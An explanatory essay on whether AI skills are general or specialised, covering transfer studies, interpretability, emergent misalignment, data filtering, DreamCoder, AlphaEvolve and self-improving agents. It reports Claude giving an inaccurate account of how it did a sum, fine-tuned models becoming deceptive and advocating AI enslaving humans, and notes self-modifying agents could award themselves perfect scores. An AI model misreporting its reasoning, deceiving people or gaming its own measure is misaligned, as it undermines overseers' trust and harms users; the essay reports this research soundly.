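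Skills transfer more easily within a field. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that practice on 1,700 coding tasks improved a model's scores on all six coding tests used, by 4.7 to 20.0 points. But a method of learning can transfer more widely. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models practised looking things up in textbooks to prove theorems, then got better at searching for information and at some kinds of learning from documents. Models that had practised mathematics with the reading chosen for them scored below the untrained model on the search test.

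*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) studies agents, which take many steps toward a goal. It reports that training carries over better to new fields when the practice tasks contain a lot of information to sort through and need long plans. Letting the model think step by step during training also helps it keep its abilities in other fields. This supports the view that different tasks share subproblems such as planning, though practice on simple tasks may not improve those shared skills.

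### General models doing specialists' work

In November 2026, OpenAI showed that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually done by models built for biology. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News. The general models did only part of the work, because specialised models helped supply the sequences and select the candidates.

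Controlling a robot is further from text. In the same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models attempt ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

Goldfeder and colleagues used proteins and laundry as examples of jobs that should go to different AIs, but one family of models has now made progress in both areas. These results are evidence against the idea that combining such different skills is hopeless. They don't show that a general model can match the best specialist, or that designing a protein and moving a robot's arm use the same parts of the network.

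### Shared features and small rules of thumb

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same internal features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite, and other features then supplied a word in the right language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language. A bundle of separate tools, one for each language, would have needed a separate change to each tool.

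Arithmetic looks much less unified. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several language models did sums with a "bag of heuristics" rather than the method children learn at school. Many small parts of the model each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range.

Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude. When it added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer while another determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. If the estimate is from 90 to 99, the answer can only be 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

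Yet the part that handled 6 and 9 also became active outside arithmetic, for example when the model was predicting the year of a journal article from its volume number. A rule of thumb that computes something narrow can still be useful for many tasks, so finding a lot of small rules doesn't show that each skill has its own set.

Krakauer and colleagues see the complexity of these mechanisms as a reason to doubt that LLMs are intelligent. They compare the mechanisms to the machines of Rube Goldberg, an American cartoonist who drew absurdly elaborate ways to do simple jobs. But they also describe better evidence of intelligence, including an internal "alphabet" that a network uses to represent regularities. Features that mean the same thing in three languages are a modest example. The method for doing sums is much closer to Goldberg's machines, so one model evidently contains both kinds of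 mechanism.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Some models have a router built in. In an ordinary transformer, every parameter helps to process every token, which is a word or part of a word. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The output is

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*),

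where *x* represents the token, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the weight the router gives it. Most of the weights are zero, and the model doesn't run those experts. If the router gives one expert a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, and they output 10 and 20, the result is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13.

Goldfeder and colleagues call such routing an acknowledgement that one set of shared parameters cannot do everything well. In their view, these models look general, but their best performance comes from internal specialisation.

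A mixture-of-experts model can have experts that specialise by topic, but it can also work well without them. In January 2024, the French company Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model, which has eight experts in each of 32 layers and uses two per layer for each token. Papers on biology and philosophy went to much the same experts. The clearest patterns involved the form of the text, such as the spaces that indent computer code. By contrast, OLMoE, a 2024 model from the Allen Institute for AI, used some experts far more for scientific papers or code than for other text.

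The router also chooses again for every token in every layer. Mixtral has 28 possible pairs of experts in each of its 32 layers, so a token can take 28³² routes, or about 10⁴⁶. A bundle of specialised tools would instead send each task to the tool built for it, such as a chess position to a chess engine. The experts also share the rest of the network, including the attention layers that relate each token to the others.

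A simpler reason for the design is that a company can build a larger model with nearly the same amount of computing, because the model doesn't use all its parameters for every word. During training, developers usually push the router to spread work evenly among the experts, since a few overloaded ones would slow everything down. This works against a neat division by subject. Mixture-of-experts models are therefore only weak evidence that skills live in separate tools, though they are good evidence that a model doesn't need every parameter for every problem.

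### A narrow lesson with broad effects

If skills were separate, teaching a model to write insecure code would affect only its code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they continued its training on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding tasks, each with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention.

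The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideas and gave dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions. On eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues first reported this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in February 2025.

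The controls suggest that the code itself did not cause the change. A model trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learned something about the intentions behind the answers. Training on number sequences from a model told to be evil had a similar effect. Those sequences often included 666 and 911.

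#### Looking for the shared part

Models may contain a general representation of what kind of person is speaking, and use it on every subject. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for this representation in a Qwen model before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious, so any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description.

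Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects and kept the four strongest directions of difference for each, out of 5,120 dimensions. The overlap between subjects averaged 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random directions would overlap by 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. Removing the shared directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without any harmful training, caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

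Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The bad advice and the broad change therefore seem to depend on the same machinery, at least in this 14-billion-parameter model. Other studies also suggest shared machinery. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models given separate harmful training and finds that three of the five most important attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, are in the same places every time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) finds moderate to high overlap between the internal changes on training questions and those on unrelated ones.

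#### How strong the effect is

The effect varies a great deal. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 sets of harmful examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. They express each change as a share of the largest possible increase:

(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

If a model deceives people in half its answers before training and in three quarters afterwards, the score is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5.

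| Model | Average of all behaviours | Deception | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Gemma-3-4B became much more deceptive but hardly any more flattering. If a single switch controlled good and bad behaviour, the scores in every column would have changed together. All these behaviours may share some machinery, but they don't share all of it. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may have a technical explanation, because the training method could adjust the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes.

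Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the effect, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for answer length. Nadaf's experiments also raise doubts about the role of intentions. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the same code presented as being for educational purposes did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. It is well established that narrow training can have broad effects, but researchers still disagree about why.

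### Leaving one subject out

Other experiments show that a model can lack knowledge of one subject with little effect on the rest of what it can do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training data, while another version used a second AI model to keep some of the harmless ones. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, with no visible loss of other abilities. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of further training.

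Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medicine out of the training data and tried to keep biology. They filtered individual tokens because a mostly harmless document can contain a few useful words on a forbidden subject. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from scraps of it in English documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing. It did about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but was not noticeably worse at biology or other subjects.

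These results are compatible with emergent misalignment because filtering removed facts, whereas harmful fine-tuning changed a tendency that affects answers on every subject. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use the dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so the models could still read and apply it. In Samuels's library model of the mind, filtering would be like removing the cookery book without affecting anyone's ability to read.

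Developers can also try to make knowledge easier to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine knowledge of a subject to chosen parameters during training and then delete those parameters. This can work even when some of the harmful text is unlabelled, because what the model learns from that text tends to end up in the same parameters. The need for a special method suggests that ordinary training does not separate subjects so neatly.

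#### Safety through missing abilities

The evidence gives some reason to hope that a model can be useful without having dangerous abilities. If an ability depends mainly on rare facts, such as how to modify a virus, leaving those facts out of the training data makes a model without internet access much less dangerous. The protection is weaker if the model can search the internet. A far more capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from the biology it was allowed to learn, and models with 1.8 or 6.9 billion parameters are too small to test this.

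An ability made up of ordinary skills is harder to leave out of a model. Deceiving someone takes an understanding of what they believe, which a good teacher also needs. There is no obvious set of documents to remove, and the argument about blue and red cars applies much more strongly. Safety then depends on how the model uses such abilities. Emergent misalignment suggests that fine-tuning a model for one questionable job may change its conduct in others, so a company that does this should also test the model on tasks far removed from that job.

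### Are these only frozen skills?

One objection is that a model can have many skills without being generally intelligent. Its parameters normally stop changing when training ends, so its skills stay fixed while the world changes. Models also need an enormous amount of practice. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, training took 200 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, for a total of 1,638,400 attempts. A person who spent ten minutes on each attempt, eight hours a day, every day, would need more than 90 years. On this view, a general intelligence must be able to learn quickly from a few examples, however many skills it has already learned slowly.

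The comparison of effort is fair and would count heavily against these models on Chollet's measure of intelligence. But frozen parameters do not rule out in-context learning, which GPT-6 Astra needed for the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The remaining objection is that what a model learns during one task does not normally change it for the next.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that models become good at what they practise, not at everything at once. AI companies have concentrated on coding and AI research, hoping that this will soon lead to superhuman ability in everything else. But the company Mechanize describes engineers who each spend a week building a practice task to correct one observed failure. If practice transferred widely, so much piecemeal work should not be necessary.

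Reed argues that for most jobs, the internet contains descriptions of the work rather than records of it. Computer code is unusual because the text is the work itself. A model that has read plenty of advice about the card game Dominion may write good advice and still play badly, and reading biographies doesn't teach anyone to become president. Simulations won't make up for the missing records if nobody knows how customers, voters or opponents will react. Models would then have to learn such jobs by doing them in the real world, which takes time.

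Much of the evidence on transfer fits this argument. Practice in coding reliably improves coding, while practice in mathematics has mixed effects on other skills. AI's mathematical proofs are also compatible with Reed's account, since a proof, like a program, is a text that a computer can check.

The protein designs and the humanoid robot are harder to explain this way, because text about proteins or walking is not a record of someone designing a protein or walking. Yet OpenAI's models had help from specialised ones, and the robot existed only in a simulation. A success rate also doesn't show how much related practice a model had in training. To separate transfer from practice, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with the related tasks and one without, and compare them on the new job. Huan, Cheng, Yang and their colleagues ran experiments much like this on small models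 and found that the benefit to other fields ranged from large to negative.

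## How a set of skills can produce new tools

A system can gain new abilities through training, which is slow, or by combining the tools it already has. How many it can gain by combining tools depends on the kinds of combination it can make. If a bundle has ten tools and only a router, which sends each job to one tool, it can do ten kinds of job. A better router would make fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't let the bundle do any new kind of job.

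### From chains to programs

A bundle can do more if one tool's output can become the next tool's input. Ten tools give 100 chains of two steps, 1,000 of three, and 111,110 in total of one to five steps. Most are useless because the tools don't fit together. A route planner, for example, can't use a chess position. But the festival's reply to the Polish letter was a chain of this kind, and a bundle that tried out chains might find other useful ones that nobody had planned.

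Every chain is still a fixed list of old steps. Suppose the festival has to put its sixty players in order of score before pairing them, and one tool compares two neighbouring players in the list and swaps them if the lower scorer comes first. If the list starts in reverse order, 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 pairs are the wrong way round. Each swap corrects only one pair, so a chain of five steps corrects at most five. A loop can sort the whole list with one instruction, which is to keep going through it until a complete pass needs no swaps. The same instruction sorts six thousand players, as long as there is enough memory to hold the list.

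Loops and memory don't help if the tools are too limited. Tools that only reorder a list can never add up the scores in it. A bundle avoids this limit if it contains a part from which it can build all the others. That part can be very simple. For example, a NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. The logical operations NOT, AND and OR can all be built from NAND gates.

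| Operation | Built from NAND | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| NOT *a* | *a* NAND *a* | 1 |
| *a* AND *b* | NOT (*a* NAND *b*) | 2 |
| *a* OR *b* | (NOT *a*) NAND (NOT *b*) | 3 |

AND, OR and NOT are enough to build any rule that turns yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. We can list every combination of inputs, use AND and NOT to describe each one that should give a yes, and join the descriptions with OR. For example, a festival player is stranded if the game ends late and the player has no car. This rule is *late* AND (NOT *car*), which takes three NAND gates.

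A circuit like this has a fixed number of inputs. But gates connected in a ring can store a value, and storage and repetition together make a computer. With enough memory, a bundle of only NAND gates would therefore be Turing-complete, meaning it could run any program.

In that sense the bundle already contains every possible tool as some combination of its skills, but the right combination still has to be found. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) explain in *DreamCoder* that searching for programs has had little impact on AI because there are too many to try. If each symbol in a program is one of 10 basic operations, there are 10¹² possible strings of 12 symbols. Checking them all at a million strings a second takes nearly 12 days, and checking all the strings of 20 symbols at the same rate takes about three million years.

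### Giving names to useful pieces

Library learning shortens the search by making useful programs shorter. Suppose 20 programs contain the same six-symbol fragment. Writing it out in every program takes 120 symbols. If the system instead stores the fragment once under a one-symbol name, it needs 6 symbols for the definition and 20 for the uses, or 26 in total.

The effect on the search is much larger. A 12-symbol program that contains the fragment now has only 7 symbols, chosen from 11 operations instead of 10. There are 11⁷ such strings, or about 1.9 × 10⁷, and checking them all takes about 20 seconds instead of 12 days.

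Each new name also slows the search for programs that don't use it. A 12-symbol program without the fragment is now one of 11¹² strings, about three times as many as before. A library of pieces that are never reused would be worse than no library, so the system has to choose carefully what to keep.

#### How DreamCoder builds its library

DreamCoder chooses the pieces itself, in a repeating cycle of solving, compressing and retraining. It first searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. Each task consists of a few examples, such as jumbled lists of numbers paired with the same lists in order. DreamCoder tries the most likely programs first and keeps up to five solutions to each task.

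It then looks for pieces that its solutions share, and adds a piece to the library if doing so reduces

length of the library + total length of the solutions when rewritten with it.

By this rule, a six-symbol fragment is worth naming if two programs use it, because 6 + 2 is less than 12, but not if only one does.

Programs can share a piece even when their original code looks different. For example, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. DreamCoder can rewrite both as "do this to each item", with a different "this" in each, which produces a basic tool of modern programming. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite programs like these, and listing them would take centuries. Ellis and colleagues found a compact representation of them all that the system can compute in minutes.

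In the last part of the cycle, DreamCoder trains a neural network to predict which pieces a task will need. About a hundred tasks are too few for this, so half the practice consists of "dreams". DreamCoder assembles pieces of the library at random, treats the result as a new problem, and solves it. If the network could narrow 11 options to 3 at each of seven steps, DreamCoder would have only 3⁷, or 2,187, programs left to check.

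#### What it learned

DreamCoder builds its library in layers. While working on lists, it first learned to pick out the items that meet a condition. It used that skill to find the largest number in a list, then built on that to find the *n*th largest. Finally, it sorted lists by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program uses five pieces of the library, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program has 32 steps when written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by trying every possibility would have taken more than 10⁷² years.

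DreamCoder also learned to edit text from examples, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." Given ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of 108 problems from a 2017 competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards. With as much computing as the competition allowed, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the winning program's 82.4%. People had supplied a different set of basic operations for each problem in the competition, but DreamCoder used one library that it had learned.

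In physics, DreamCoder started with arithmetic and simple operations on lists, and received numerical examples of 60 laws and identities. After eight cycles it had learned 93% of them. Its library included a general form of the inverse square law, which it used for both gravity and electric charge. Krakauer and colleagues used this idea to illustrate doing "more with less", and doubted that a collection of calculators could ever have it. DreamCoder, which started with little more than a collection of calculators, found it because storing one general law takes less space than storing two separate ones.

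Ellis and colleagues tested versions of the system that saved each finished program as a new tool without looking for shared pieces. These versions solved fewer new problems than the full system. Engineers take much the same approach when they add finished tools to a bundle one at a time.

DreamCoder still needed a lot of help. It learned a separate library for each field from tasks that people had chosen, and the early tasks had to be easy enough to solve without a library. It also depended on a good starting set of operations. When Ellis and colleagues gave it only a minimal programming language from 1959, it took about five days on 64 processors to learn to solve 20 exercises like those in introductory programming courses.

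### Skills that agents write for themselves

Language models start with far more knowledge than DreamCoder because they are trained on a great deal of code. In 2023, an agent called Voyager learned to play the video game Minecraft by saving programs that worked and using them in later ones. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, from the same year, describes a method in which a powerful model writes a short program for each type of task so that a cheaper model can use it.

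Today a skill is usually a folder of written instructions that may also contain programs, templates and worked examples. An agent reads the folder when a task calls for it, and the model's parameters stay the same. More than two million skills were publicly available when *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much they help. The test has 87 tasks, most of which would take a specialist one to four hours, and a program marks the results. The skills in the test must give general advice about a kind of problem and may not contain the answer.

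Across 18 combinations of model and software, skills curated by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of these combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills and then attempt the task using only those.

| Model | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Skills curated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
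| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did better with no skills than with skills they had written themselves. Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes never opened these skills, that writing them took effort away from the task, and that some of the advice in them was wrong but confidently stated. *SoK* (2026) describes an earlier version of the test in which self-written skills lowered performance by 1.3 percentage points.

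These agents were not doing library learning, because they wrote their skills before solving any problems and so had no successful work to learn from. DreamCoder names a piece of code only after it has solved several problems that share it. An agent that writes down what it already knows gains only more text to read. Skills written by people did help, adding the most in natural science (28.8 percentage points) and the least in mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues attribute this difference to how much of each field's practical know-how the models had already learned in training.

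People can make the same mistake. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) found that some human-written skills explained things an agent could already do and missed the part it found difficult. For a travel-planning task, the skills were mostly instructions to run certain programs, which the agent could have learned to use by reading their code.

Self-written skills can improve if a system keeps revising them. *Skill∞* (October 2026) starts with a generic skill and optimises it automatically. On SkillsBench tasks, agents succeeded 60.7% of the time with the optimised skills, 56.4% with human-curated ones, 45.5% with none and 42.9% with skills the agent wrote without this optimisation. The optimised skills came first in software engineering, media and mathematics, but not in the other five fields. So the earlier failures probably came more from the method than from any fixed limit on what a model can write.

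### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also improves programs by repeated revision. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses it to speed up calculations on encrypted data, describes the steps:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores solutions.
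2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its archive and puts them in a prompt.
3. Language models act as the proposer and suggest changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
5. The best correct programs go into the archive, and the process returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve keeps a variety of programs in its archive, not just the current best program and close copies of it. It can develop several groups of programs separately, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. This makes the search less likely to get stuck improving an idea that leads nowhere.

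One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that accounts for most of the computation in neural networks. Multiplying two 4-by-4 grids by the standard method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4-by-4 grid can be treated as a 2-by-2 grid of smaller 2-by-2 grids, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. *Strassen, minus one* explains that AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48.

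This reduction is greater for larger grids. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 divides into 4-by-4 blocks five times over, so the number of multiplications falls from 49⁵, about 282 million, to 48⁵, about 255 million. That is nearly 10% fewer, not counting the additions, which also take time.

AlphaEvolve has found better programs for very different jobs. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists scheduling work in data centres, designing computer circuits, and improving code that other programs had generated. The same proposer can work on all of these because a person changes the evaluator each time.

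Writing a good evaluator can be most of the work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user usually provides it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which hidden constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. An evaluator is easy to get wrong. If the one for the festival's pairing program only checked that nobody met the same opponent twice, a program that paired nobody would get full marks.

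Other developers have since built open versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which uses models anyone can download. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems and did worse on the other four, so the method does not depend on one company's best model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves a program that someone has asked for, but it doesn't change the proposer. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies a similar process to the proposer's own code. It is partly named after the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. That machine would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost impossible to find for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

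The system begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that lets it read files, edit them and run programs. In each round, the system selects agents from an archive, and each one examines its own code and writes a modified version. The new agents then attempt a set of programming tasks. The system adds those that can still edit code to the archive with their scores and discards the rest.

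The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same, so all the improvement came from the code around it, such as better tools for viewing and editing files. The system had made these tools for itself, starting with a general model and a few basic tools.

As in AlphaEvolve, the archive keeps more than the current best, because a mediocre agent may contain a change that becomes valuable after two or three more changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), builds on this by judging an agent partly by how well its descendants do. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its tools while working on a task instead of between rounds.

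*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) treats self-improvement as a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. This wouldn't work for most other skills. For example, a chess program that gets better at chess doesn't get better at rewriting chess programs.

People also set the rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive, and the agents could not change those rules. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents can edit the procedure that modifies them, and have improved in several fields. They still need a measure of success that they cannot freely rewrite, since otherwise they could give themselves a perfect score without improving.

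### New algorithms for old problems

In October and November 2026, OpenAI released algorithms for two of the most common calculations in computing, matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform. An internal model produced both algorithms, which beat every method people had found in more than fifty years of trying.

#### Matrix multiplication

Mathematicians compare matrix multiplication methods by an exponent. If the exponent is 3, multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by 2³, or 8.

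| Method | Exponent | Effect of doubling *n* |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times the work |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, explains that OpenAI's model gave a non-constructive proof, which means it showed that the new algorithms exist without writing one out. Within weeks, Pass had published an explicit version, and so had Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

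Pass's method resembles library learning. OpenAI's AI had supplied a proof, and Pass found a reusable construction in it, which he generalised and called a "packing". A packing replaces many multiplications of polynomials with fewer. He then combined packings to get larger savings.

In November, OpenAI's model proved that no matrix multiplication method can have an exponent below 2.25. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. If a faster algorithm existed, applying it repeatedly would shrink a certain kind of network below the size another theorem allows.

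AlphaEvolve could not have produced this result in its usual way, because however long its search runs, it can establish only that nothing better has been found so far. Toolmakers can stop looking once they have a proof that nothing better exists.

#### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a recorded sound, into its component frequencies. Since 1965 the standard method has been the fast Fourier transform, which takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. OpenAI's October algorithm replaced log *N* with log *N* raised to a power just below 1, which Aaronson (2026) writes as 0.9999999999999 in *The Mathocalypse*. For a million samples, this change would save far less than one of the standard method's roughly 20 million operations.

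The November algorithm replaces log *N* with roughly its square root, which for a million samples reduces it from about 20 to about 4.5. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new method processes many signals together, so that a polynomial correctly predicts almost every result. The method then corrects the few wrong results, whose positions are known in advance. OpenAI's model also proved that no method of this general type can do substantially better.

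The proofs that neither calculation can go any faster share a central idea, which is to assign tables of numbers a value based on geometry. One new concept therefore settled two questions that researchers had mostly studied separately. This is good evidence against the view that AI can only do more when given more resources, although it doesn't show whether the model found the connection by itself or a person suggested it.

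Neither algorithm is likely to speed up real computers soon. The estimates count arithmetic operations but ignore the time needed to move data, and the hidden constants may be enormous. Maier calculates that, even without those problems, the Fourier method could save at most a factor of four or five on a million samples. Aaronson expects practical uses to come later, once mathematicians understand the ideas and apply them elsewhere.

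#### How the model found them

The October release used a simpler setup than AlphaEvolve or the Darwin Gödel Machine. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. Each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The proof-checking language Lean was the evaluator for many results.

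OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* puts the published results in 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of them. That is a very high rate for open problems in mathematics, though it would be poor for a calculator, and a reliable checker makes the failures easy to discard.

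### What each system started with

| System | What people gave it | What it made | Who set the goal | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | Basic operations and example tasks | Libraries of reusable programs | Researchers | A check against the examples |
| Agents in SkillsBench | A trained language model and a task | Instructions and programs for their own use | The people who wrote the tasks | A test program for each task |
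| AlphaEvolve | Language models, a starting program and an evaluator | Improved programs, including a new way to multiply matrices | The user | The evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model and a simple coding agent | Better coding agents | Researchers | Programming tests |
| OpenAI's internal model | About 4,000 mathematical problems | Proofs, including proofs that faster algorithms exist | Mathematicians who posed the problems, and OpenAI, which chose them | Lean for many results, and mathematicians |

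To make new tools, a bundle of skills needs four additions: a way to combine its parts that includes loops and memory, a way to propose candidates, a way to evaluate them, and a place to store those that work. Storage is unnecessary for making a single tool, as most of OpenAI's results show, but without it each new tool starts from the same place as the one before. The agents in SkillsBench could write and save programs, but they did badly because they saved their advice before it had been tested.

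### Whether the proposer must be general

In principle, the proposer needs no knowledge. A program that lists every possible string of symbols in order of length, combined with an evaluator that detects success, will eventually find any tool that the evaluator can detect. It can run the candidates in turns, so that one that never stops doesn't block the others. Nobody would call the part that lists strings intelligent. The search is too slow to be practical, though, since finding a program of 20 symbols could take millions of years.

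A proposer with relevant knowledge can be slow and still succeed. If one suggestion in a thousand works and each takes a minute to test, the search should take about 17 hours. A narrow proposer can be good enough within one field, as DreamCoder's small networks were for editing text and sorting lists.

Making tools on demand in any field is harder, because a network trained to edit text won't have learned which operations matter in physics. One solution is a proposer that already covers many fields, such as AlphaEvolve's language models. Another is a learning method that trains a new narrow proposer for each field. DreamCoder did this in eight fields, so its generality came from its learning method rather than from any one of its networks. The "skill acquisition module" that a commenter suggested to Armstrong would work in much the same way.

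These results bear on Soares's objection that Drexler's service for creating services would already be a general intelligence. DreamCoder is evidence that a builder can work in several fields without a broad understanding of the world, but its problems were small, and people prepared a suitable course of tasks for each field. The systems that have made important tools in 2025 and 2026 all use large language models as proposers. So in practice Soares seems to be right so far, at least in that a powerful builder needs broad knowledge. A better test would compare a team of narrow proposers with one broad model across many fields, using the same evaluator and computing budget.

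The evaluator can be much simpler than the proposer. Lean can check proofs from any branch of mathematics using a few fixed rules, none of which cover why a theorem matters or how someone might think of a proof. Few other fields have such a general checker. The council could have checked a pairing program against the written conditions, but there were no conditions for a bus program until someone thought of asking for one.

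## Who decides which tool to make?

Nobody saw that the festival needed a bus program, so nobody ordered one. To order one unprompted, the bundle would have to notice a failure, trace it to a missing tool, decide whether the tool is worth making, specify it, test it without an outside judge, and keep it.

### The festival bundle, step by step

Suppose the bundle can write any program that someone specifies. On Friday evening, twenty players miss the last bus. Several ask the bundle how to get home, and the router sends each request to the route planner, which correctly replies that the next bus leaves in the morning. Every tool has worked, so a router that checks only for errors would record each request as a success.

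A simple alarm that counts requests could do better. If the route planner usually gets two such requests an hour and suddenly gets twenty, the alarm could flag the change, but the bus would already have gone.

The jump in requests could have several causes, such as a closed road, an out-of-date timetable or long games. Finding the right one requires comparing when the games ended with when the bus left and working out whether a forecast at noon would have helped, but no tool in the bundle is designed to do this.

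The next question is whether a forecasting program is worth making. Suppose a programmer would need two hours at £50 an hour, and without the program twenty players would each pay £30 for a taxi on both remaining evenings. The program would cost £100 and could save £1,200. But starting play an hour earlier might save the same amount at no cost, so whatever decides whether to make the tool must also consider solutions that aren't tools.

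The specification needs a threshold. The program might warn any player without a car who has more than a one in ten chance of missing the bus. Lowering the threshold would leave fewer people stranded but cause more false alarms.

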